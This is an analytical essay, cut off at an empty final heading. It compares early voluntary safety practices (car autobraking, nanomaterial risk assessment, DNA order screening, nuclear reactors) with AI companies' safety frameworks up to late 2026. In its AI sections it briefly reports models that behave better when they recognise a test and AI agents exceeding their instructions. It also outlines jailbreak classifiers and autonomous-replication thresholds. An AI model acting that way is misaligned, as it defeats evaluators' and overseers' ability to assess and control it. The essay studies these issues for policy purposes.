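The equipment and training that companies already have, called an installed base, make it more expensive to adopt a different standard. Suppose ten developers have adopted one audit design. If the standards committee chooses another, each pays 5 million to switch and 10 million for the new design, or 150 million in total. If only one of the ten had acted early, choosing the alternative would add 15 million, because the other nine would have to pay for some design anyway. The committee is right to count these costs, but they give whichever design spread first an advantage unrelated to how well it works.

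Finally, officials hesitate to forbid what the leading companies do. A ban would affect the products most people use, draw well-funded opposition, and lead people to ask why officials had allowed the practice until then. A minimum standard set slightly below what those companies already do avoids these problems.

### A leader that wants a weaker rule

*Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), shows how a company could exploit a regulator that sets minimum quality standards. Two firms sell products of different quality. Normally the regulator would set a minimum, then the firms would choose their quality levels and compete on price. In the paper's model, the high-quality firm commits to its quality level before the regulator acts. The regulator responds by setting a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and total welfare falls.

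A simple textbook model of such a market illustrates how this can happen. Each buyer's gain from a product is t times its quality, minus the price, with t spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. Reaching quality s costs a firm s²/2, and making each unit costs nothing. The regulator wants to maximize the sum of profits and buyers' gains, which in this model means setting the highest minimum quality at which the weaker firm can still break even. The results below are multiplied by 1,000.

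| | No standard | Regulator moves first | Leader commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 253 | 264 | 243 |
| Other firm's quality | 48 | 96 | 94 |
| Leader's profit | 24.4 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Total welfare | 69.2 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

A minimum standard hurts the leader because it makes the rival's product more like the leader's, which forces prices down. If the regulator sets the standard first, the leader raises its quality to stay ahead. If the leader can commit first, it holds its quality down. A demanding standard would then leave the two products so similar that price competition would bankrupt the weaker firm, so the regulator accepts a lower one. The leader gains only 0.2 from committing first, while buyers lose 2.9.

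Buyers are still better off than with no standard. That agrees with a related working paper, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, which finds that a minimum standard leads both firms to improve their products and cut their prices. The damage occurs because the leader can commit before the rules are set, so Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the rules themselves.

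The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. The leader's choice must be hard to reverse, because otherwise the regulator could expect the leader to improve its product once the standard was in place. The regulator must be unable to commit to a standard before the leader chooses. The regulator must also already know what quality costs, so that it learns nothing from the leader. In the CFC case, however, DuPont's offer mattered because it was informative.

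The textbook version also assumes that all the benefits of quality go to buyers, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people who never bought it. A regulator that counted this harm might prefer to let a careless developer go out of business. The leader could then no longer protect itself by keeping its rival close to bankruptcy.

In other models, a leader can push the standard up. In Puller (2006), a firm that innovates may provoke a stricter rule. The firm has to meet that rule itself, which is a reason to hold back, but its rivals have to meet it too and may find it harder, which is a reason to go ahead. Whether the firm innovates depends on which effect is larger. An AI developer with an unusually cheap way to secure its models might therefore want a strict security standard, while one that had struggled with its own safeguards might keep quiet about how much they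 could achieve. Theory alone doesn't establish which is more common.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised in March 2016 to make these systems standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund.

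According to IIHS (2016), NHTSA thought carmakers' promise to fit automatic brakes would make them standard three years sooner than a regulation could. IIHS estimated that those three years would bring 28,000 fewer crashes and 12,000 fewer injuries. It later raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries for the period to 2025, in *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*. These forecasts are based on the rate at which the systems prevent rear-end crashes, and they depend on how soon carmakers would have fitted the brakes anyway.

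The carmakers promised much less about performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said standards so low would save few if any lives (Associated Press, *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, 2016). He also called the deal unenforceable and said it should have included a 40 mph test (Center for Auto Safety, *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal*, 2016).

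Ditlow's organisation and two others had asked NHTSA in January 2016 to make automatic emergency braking compulsory. Center for Auto Safety's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* reports that NHTSA missed its 120-day legal deadline to answer and that consumer advocates took it to court. The agency refused the request a year after receiving it.

In the refusal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), NHTSA relied heavily on the carmakers' promise. It expected the promise and consumer ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a regulation. It saw no market failure to correct, worried that such an early rule might stall better versions of the technology, and said it could start on a rule later if necessary. The document lists carmakers, their trade associations, IIHS and the US and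 Canadian regulators as attending the meetings that led to the promise. Consumer groups had a separate meeting, less than seven weeks before the announcement.

Up to this point, the case supports the fear that voluntary action displaces regulation. Lyon and two colleagues argued in 2000 that such displacement rarely harms the public, because campaigners save their resources and can press for more later. That is roughly what happened, though it took an act of Congress, which in November 2021 ordered NHTSA to require the brakes. The agency issued its rule in 2024.

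| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph in tests at up to 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
| Coverage | At least 95% of each carmaker's vehicles | Every new car and light truck |
| Penalty for failure | Bad publicity | Enforcement under federal law |

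NHTSA explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage happen at speeds above 25 mph, the highest speed the promise covered. It estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

NHTSA didn't adopt the performance levels in the promise. Its tests came mostly from its own consumer ratings programme, and its specifications for test dummies relied largely on ISO standards. But the promise had made the rule much cheaper. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 already had the brakes, so NHTSA expected most manufacturers to need only better software, with an extra sensor on 5% of vehicles. It estimated the total cost at $354 million a year and the benefits at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. Early adoption helped the public here because carmakers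 could build on equipment they already had. An audit contract or a testing routine might be harder to extend.

Without the promise, NHTSA might have started on a regulation in January 2017. It said at the time that rules often take six to ten years to reach full effect in new vehicles, which would have meant 2023 to 2027. The actual rule was due to bind most carmakers in September 2029. The promise may therefore have brought weak brakes sooner but delayed strong ones by at least two years. But a rule written around 2018 would probably have been less demanding, because NHTSA based its 2024 requirements partly on tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided a collision at higher speeds than its earlier tests had used.

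The rule is still not in force. In June 2024, carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). That November, the agency made small changes, correcting an error in one pedestrian test and clarifying the rules on warning signals, but rejected the other requests (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

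On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the technology has improved less than expected and that 2025 models struggle in tests at high speed and in poor light. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the agency had tested what many cars could do and the rule binds all of them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary. By NHTSA's estimate, two more years without the rule would mean about 724 more deaths, minus any that carmakers prevent by complying early.

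A week later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that carmakers had met the last part of their promise, and that many current systems work far better than it required. IIHS attributes part of this to its own public crash-prevention ratings, whose tests it made harder in 2024 by raising the speeds and adding a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Carmakers wanted good scores, so they kept improving their systems after fulfilling the promise.

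### DuPont's framework for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are made of particles so small, usually under 100 billionths of a metre, that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In 2005 little was known about which of them were dangerous. DuPont's chief executive and the president of Environmental Defense, a US environmental group, called for caution in a joint newspaper article that year, and the two organisations began writing a method for assessing the risks. Goode (2007), in *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, writes that scientists, companies and officials contributed, and that the partners released a draft for public review in February 2007.

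The final Nano Risk Framework came out on 21 June 2007. It has six steps, from describing a material and its life cycle to deciding what to do and revisiting that decision as evidence arrives. Environmental Defense (2007) said it was meant for companies of any size, regulators and universities worldwide.

Two months earlier, a coalition of labour and public-interest groups had rejected it. In an open letter that the campaign group ETC Group published, they called the voluntary approach "fundamentally flawed". A longer extract in Foresight Institute's *Environmental groups dispute about nanotechnology* shows that they objected mainly to industry and its allies taking over a role that belonged to the public and government. Their decision not to take part made their position clear, but it also meant that the people most worried about corporate influence had no hand in the text.

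ISO published a technical report on the same subject, ISO/TR 13121, in May 2011. 2020 Science's *International Standards Organization guidelines for evaluating nanomaterial risks* (2011) describes it as "unashamedly based" on the framework, with much of the same structure and content. The article also mentions a different complaint about the framework, that small firms would find it too complicated and burdensome. The ISO report covers how to use reasonable assumptions to manage risks when information is incomplete, according to ANSI's *New International Guidelines Outline Process for Evaluating Risk in Nanotechnology* (2011).

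Judged by p, the framework was a great success. Within four years a recognised standards body had endorsed most of it, and the report was still in the catalogue in March 2024, when ISO marked it for revision (ISO, 2011). But an ISO technical report contains only information and advice, with no requirements to comply with. DuPont had shown that a company could carry out such an assessment, but it hadn't shown that other companies would.

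Without the framework, ISO would probably have written something similar later, since most risk assessment methods follow comparable steps. The text became a standard without much difficulty, perhaps because it was voluntary. The critics wanted compulsory regulation, and there is little sign that the framework prevented or hastened it. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened a voluntary reporting programme for nanomaterials in 2008 and made some reporting compulsory in 2017.

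### Rival rules for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have to watch for customers who want part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 the industry argued over how carefully to screen orders. Two large suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and Geneart in Germany, proposed software that would compare each order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences and leave little for human experts to do. The International Association Synthetic Biology, a mostly German trade group, was drafting a code under which experts would examine suspicious matches. Expert review costs more, but it can catch threats that are not on any list.

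Both sides published protocols that November. By then DNA2.0 and Geneart had joined three other suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which said its members had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium's protocol included expert review, so the cheaper plan disappeared before it could become normal practice. The rival draft gave customers and officials something better to compare the cheaper plan with, which outside criticism of a single draft often fails to do.

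The US government issued draft guidance in the same month and a final version in October 2010. Like the consortium's protocol, the guidance recommended checking customers and orders, following up suspicious results and keeping records for eight years. It was less strict than the trade group's code in one respect, because an order needed attention only if its closest match was an organism or toxin on an official list. The government didn't broaden this until 2023, when it revised the guidance to cover other sequences known to make organisms harmful. It also told suppliers to prepare to check stretches of DNA as short as 50 units, instead of 200, by October 2026.

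ISO 20688-2, a standard for producing synthetic genes, appeared in 2024, 15 years after the original protocols. It kept their basic combination of customer and sequence screening. An early adopter that had built its system around both would have had little to replace, while one that had dismissed its experts and bought software that screened against a fixed list would have had to start again.

US officials had been considering screening since at least 2006, so some guidance would probably have appeared without the companies, though it might not have included expert review. The two drafts competed for only a few months. If the software plan had come out a year earlier, most suppliers might have adopted it before anyone offered an alternative.

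Agreement on the practice did not prove that it worked. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. Suppliers don't publish how many dangerous orders they catch or miss, so outsiders had no way to notice the weakness for most of those 15 years.

### How submarines shaped nuclear power

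Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant because the US Navy adopted it first. The navy wanted a compact engine for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor developed from a naval project.

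American manufacturers therefore had years of experience with light water when electricity companies began to buy reactors. In the 1960s they offered complete plants at fixed, loss-making prices to win orders, and they learned more from each plant they built. Cowan argues that by the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had too large a lead. This is the process Arthur's model describes, with the navy as the first adopter. The navy had chosen sensibly for itself, but power stations, unlike submarines, don't need to be small.

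Regulators then based safety rules on the kinds of reactors already in use. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria written for water-cooled plants like those it had licensed. Companies with other designs had to work out with officials which criteria applied and what should replace the rest. In 2019 Congress told the commission's successor to produce a framework for every type of reactor by the end of 2027.

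It is harder to say whether the world ended up with a worse reactor. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's account. It notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and that light water was not the obvious choice over them or over heavy-water designs. But the article relies on Cowan for this, so it adds little independent support.

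Countries that chose other reactor designs offer a rough counterfactual, and their records differ. Canada built heavy-water reactors that ran well on natural uranium, without the costly enrichment that light water requires. Britain stayed with gas cooling and did badly. It began building Dungeness B, a second-generation gas-cooled station, in 1965, but the station produced no electricity until 1983. Cowan's argument that the navy's choice decided which design won is stronger than the suggestion that a better design lost.

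### What separates the good cases from the bad

Early practice shaped what followed in all four cases, but only sometimes for the better. It seems to matter whether critics could influence the text, whether outsiders could see results, and whether a regulator was free to demand more.

| Case | Critics' influence | Published results | Regulator free to go further | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
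| Emergency braking | Little | Yes, yearly reports and test scores | Yes, and Congress made it act | Much stricter rule, not yet in force |
| Nano Risk Framework | Some; one group co-wrote it, others refused | Few | Yes, but it did little | Advice close to the original |
| DNA screening | Strong, from a rival trade group | No | Yes, but it issued only guidance | Better protocol at once, then slow progress |
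| Light-water reactors | Very little | Partly, though subsidies and fixed prices hid costs | In principle, but it also promoted nuclear power | Rules written around the design |

Critics with a real alternative appear to have had the most influence at the start. The German trade group changed the result with a draft that companies could adopt the same month. The car-safety groups had detailed objections but only one meeting, and the carmakers' tests stayed as weak as before.

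Published results seem to help later standards improve. Anyone could look up how each carmaker's brakes performed, so NHTSA had evidence for a stricter rule and the manufacturers had a reason to exceed their promise. Nobody could compare DNA suppliers' screening this way, and it improved slowly after 2009.

The regulator's independence may explain the contrast between the brakes and the reactors. NHTSA first accepted the industry's promise instead of issuing a rule, but later replaced that promise with a far more demanding rule. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, so it had less reason to question a design it had helped spread.

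This suggests that the standards body OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to open by early 2027 could set good standards without government oversight, as long as governments remain free to set stricter ones. A bigger concern would be if outside researchers had no vote on the drafts, or if companies didn't have to publish how their safeguards performed.

Four cases can't establish any of this. If improvement were a coin toss, the four results would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching any given pattern of yes and no. Checking three features with different patterns would give a 3 in 16 chance, about 19%, that one of them fits perfectly by accident. The real cases are also less clear-cut, because several entries are "some" or "partly," and someone with a different theory could fill those in differently.

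The cases that differ in these features also differ in other ways. Brakes are easy to test on a track, while a supplier that screens DNA may never learn whether it stopped an attacker. Reactors last for decades and cars for about 15 years, so car regulators get many more chances to change the rules. Either difference could explain the results just as well as the features in the table do.

People write histories of early practices that became standards or lost a famous contest, but seldom of those that a few companies tried and quietly dropped. Relying on these histories exaggerates how much early adopters influence standards, so a developer should be slow to assume that acting first will raise its own p by as much as 0.2. A fairer test would first list every safety practice that companies in one industry adopted early, then check which ones a standards body endorsed and whether they worked.

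## What happened when AI companies committed first?

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a leading AI company. At the time, no law or standard specified how developers should manage catastrophic risks from their models. The RSP is the best-documented early commitment in AI because Anthropic has logged each change to it, including two rewrites and six other amendments.

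### The 2023 design

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from if-then commitments, such as stricter safeguards for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023 and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

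When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it said it had originally hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, which might in time become an industry standard or a law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

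In Anthropic's own assessment, its staff built stronger safeguards because of the policy, and rivals adopted similar ones. But the thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, and governments moved slowly.

### Did other companies copy Anthropic?

Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the RSP. OpenAI published the trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after it. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. They also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but several missed that deadline.

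The order of events is consistent with imitation, but the companies also had a common source. ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and later became the nonprofit METR, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic credited it with inspiring the RSP. The British government also pushed for such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety practices and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it recommended. In October 2023, OpenAI said it was already working on such a policy.

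OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the general structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards but not Anthropic's safety levels, as one would expect if all three had drawn on the same advice. Anthropic's main contribution was probably to show that a leading company would publish such a policy, much as DuPont showed that a company could give up CFCs. A reasonable guess is that this led the others to publish their frameworks some months earlier, and that most leading companies would have had one by 2025 anyway.

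Anthropic also points out that some companies now use classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI activated such safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. By then, staff at both companies were worried about their models' biological capabilities, so OpenAI had a reason to act regardless of what Anthropic did.

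The evidence that companies' early commitments had influence is stronger for the law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. No leading developer had one before September 2023, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. But officials again set the minimum somewhat below what the leading companies had promised. California's law, for example, requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer choose the thresholds.

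California wrote the practice of publishing a framework into law two years after Anthropic started it, but many of the specific rules in Anthropic's framework lasted only 13 months.

### What went out of date

Anthropic replaced the original policy on 15 October 2024. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for each major change.

| 2023 rule | October 2024 replacement | Anthropic's reason |
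|---|---|---|
| Use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities in tests | Match the effort a likely attacker would make | New research makes fixed methods outdated |
| Keep a sixfold safety buffer | Estimate informally what further scaling will do | Nobody can yet predict the right buffer with confidence |
| Test every three months | Test after six months' worth of improvements | Frequent tests left too little time for good ones |
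| Apply ASL-3 to models capable of autonomous replication | Treat that ability as a reason for more tests | The abilities first considered didn't require ASL-3 |
| Use tests chosen in advance | Argue that the model is well short of each threshold | The most accurate tests change too often |

The first rule existed because some of a model's abilities may not appear unless testers draw them out, for instance by giving it tools or extra training. The second was about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Testers were supposed to flag a model while it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Since Anthropic tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, this buffer would have left a 1.5-fold margin by the next test. The arithmetic was sensible, but nobody knew how to measure how much more effective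 compute a model needed to become dangerous.

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic had used autonomous replication as a provisional threshold while working out which abilities were most threatening. In the same update, the company added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, which proved far more important two years later.

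These changes could have been corrections or retreats. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) admits four lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and taking the best answer. In one subject, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk.

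Anthropic later relaxed the rules involved in two of these lapses. It missed a testing deadline by three days and then doubled the interval. It may have learned that the deadline was a bad one, or may have found it inconvenient. Its explanation that hurried tests are worse is plausible, and it reported the lapses itself. But outsiders will find the new rules harder to check. An auditor with the company's records could easily tell whether it had used 1% of its compute for this purpose or tested every three months, but would need judgement to decide whether it had matched the effort of a likely attacker.

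These mistakes had minor consequences. Little of the company's equipment or organisation depended on the exact numbers, so both K and S in the two-period rule were small. A change in March 2025 had larger consequences. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below, because capabilities didn't fall into neat levels. It could now develop ASL-3 models without first saying when ASL-4 would apply.

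### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It decided to act as if the model had, though it hadn't established this.

The company had published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024. The first of four layers would let only vetted partners with a beneficial purpose use a less restricted model. In the second, classifiers would check users' requests in real time and score each answer as the model wrote it, so they could stop a dangerous one partway through. In the third, a slower system would review conversations afterward, using a cheap model to pick out suspicious ones for a better model to examine. The last layer would find new jailbreaks (ways of tricking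 a model into ignoring its restrictions) and retrain the classifiers to block them.

To protect its model weights from theft, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to them. It also planned to allow only approved software on company computers and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

On 14 May, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Anthropic may have been right, but it can't expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust when it narrowed the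 requirement just before having to meet it.

The decision to activate the safeguards was easier to defend, even though Anthropic didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost 10 million a year, including the annoyance to legitimate users, and would prevent 200 million of expected harm a year if the model was dangerous. They would then be worth having if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 5%.

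Convincing other people was harder. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. It could no longer use the tests to argue that the risk was low, but it also couldn't show that the risk was high, since someone who gets correct answers from a model may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

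This problem is worse when successes are rare. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure without help and a model raises this to 15%. Researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large would take even longer to organise, and might measure the effect of a model that few people still used.

In May 2025, Anthropic's evidence was good enough to justify its own precautions but too uncertain to persuade many governments or rivals. The company had hoped to use such moments to persuade others to act.

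### Version 3.0

Anthropic published its second rewrite on 24 February 2026. It said three problems had together made the old structure unworkable: the evidence about thresholds was ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. As an example of the last problem, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet meet its highest standard for protecting model weights and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

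Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Show that even well-funded groups can't reliably bypass the safeguards or steal the model |
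| Models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | Record all critical development work, use AI to look for threats in the records, and start ambitious security projects | Show that nobody, including hostile states and the company's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), one developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. Its remaining promises about pausing depend on what competitors do.

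Two kinds of document replaced the old requirements. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic reports whether it meets them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of the company's models and explain whether the benefits justify those dangers. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the report.

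The first goals varied in difficulty. Anthropic had promised to launch several ambitious security projects and announced on 2 April, less than six weeks later, that it had done so. Launching a project is easy, and the company then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A better test was its promise to build a system that could find ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page reports that the company succeeded in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. The goal was specific and the company could have failed to meet it, though Anthropic assessed the result itself.

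Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated the July version as current in mid-November. The AI research threshold caused the most trouble. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. By July the company had also decided that AI must be making overall progress accelerate, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

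The July version also required Anthropic to share an unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but employees are among the few people who can notice if a public report is misleading.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in February 2026 by arguing that requirements a company can't meet distort its assessment of risk. If finding a model dangerous means installing a safeguard that costs 20 million, managers may complain, but they can pay. But if it means halting the business until governments help build something that doesn't yet exist, managers and the staff who run the tests have a strong reason to interpret every doubtful result as reassuring. Achievable targets had worked at Anthropic, where people across the company built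 the ASL-3 safeguards because they knew it needed them to launch its next model.

Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. Some had joined Anthropic or defended it publicly because they believed it would stop if it couldn't make its models safe. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and said it would change. That is a fair answer about details such as the three-month interval, but many people took the policy seriously because of the promise to pause.

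The critics also thought the revision showed that early commitments bind a company only while they are easy to keep. The record partly supports them. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 promise, which by its own account was a reasonable burden, and dropped the more demanding promises before they could take effect. If companies generally behave this way, outsiders learn little from a promise, because they might already have guessed that the company would act on safety when doing so was manageable.

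Defenders can answer that the likely alternative was worse. A company determined never to break a promise could have kept the wording but interpreted it so loosely that it required nothing, and outsiders would have had more trouble noticing. Defenders can also point to Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, which no promise appears to have required. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and a promise to pause was meant to remove that discretion.

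Abandoning the promise also did Anthropic fairly little apparent harm. In the worked example, a public promise raised S from 5 million to 20 million. Anthropic took some criticism for dropping its best-known promise, and nine months later it raised $81 billion on the stock market. Nobody knows how much trust or how many recruits it lost through the change, but concern for its reputation alone didn't make it keep the promise.

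### The threshold arrives

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the AI research threshold. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on any current model.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, just under two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned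 towards thinking they had not.

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, a similar threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. The current policy requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans and submit heavily redacted Risk Reports to outside review. Critics can say that the company dropped the demanding ASL-4 requirement less than nine months before it would have applied.

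Karnofsky's side can argue that a company would have been much less likely to answer honestly under the old rule. The calculated factor was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so a company facing a requirement it couldn't meet could easily have kept reporting that it was below the threshold. Anthropic instead declared, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. That is some evidence for his argument, but companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks early. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

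### Evaluators inside the company

The RSP took 20 months to produce its first major new safeguards. In autumn 2026, companies admitted outside evaluators to work on their premises within weeks of promising to do so.

The argument for such access is that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do serious damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo argues that no final test could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

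In early September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the other companies.

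Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic. The evidence of influence is stronger here than in 2023, because Altman promised the same unusual arrangement within days. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to offer outsiders more access. From late August, reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions had appeared every week or two, and OpenAI was responsible for several of them.

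### The White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it covers audits, internal controls and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026) was less impressed, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

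The accord covers more companies than Amodei's pledge but requires less of them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A firm that reviewed a company's paperwork for two weeks might count as an auditor, but it wouldn't have an employee's access. Even this weak commitment was new for Nvidia and xAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic could now meet it while doing less than their chief executives had promised earlier in the month.

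### What the evaluators may see and publish

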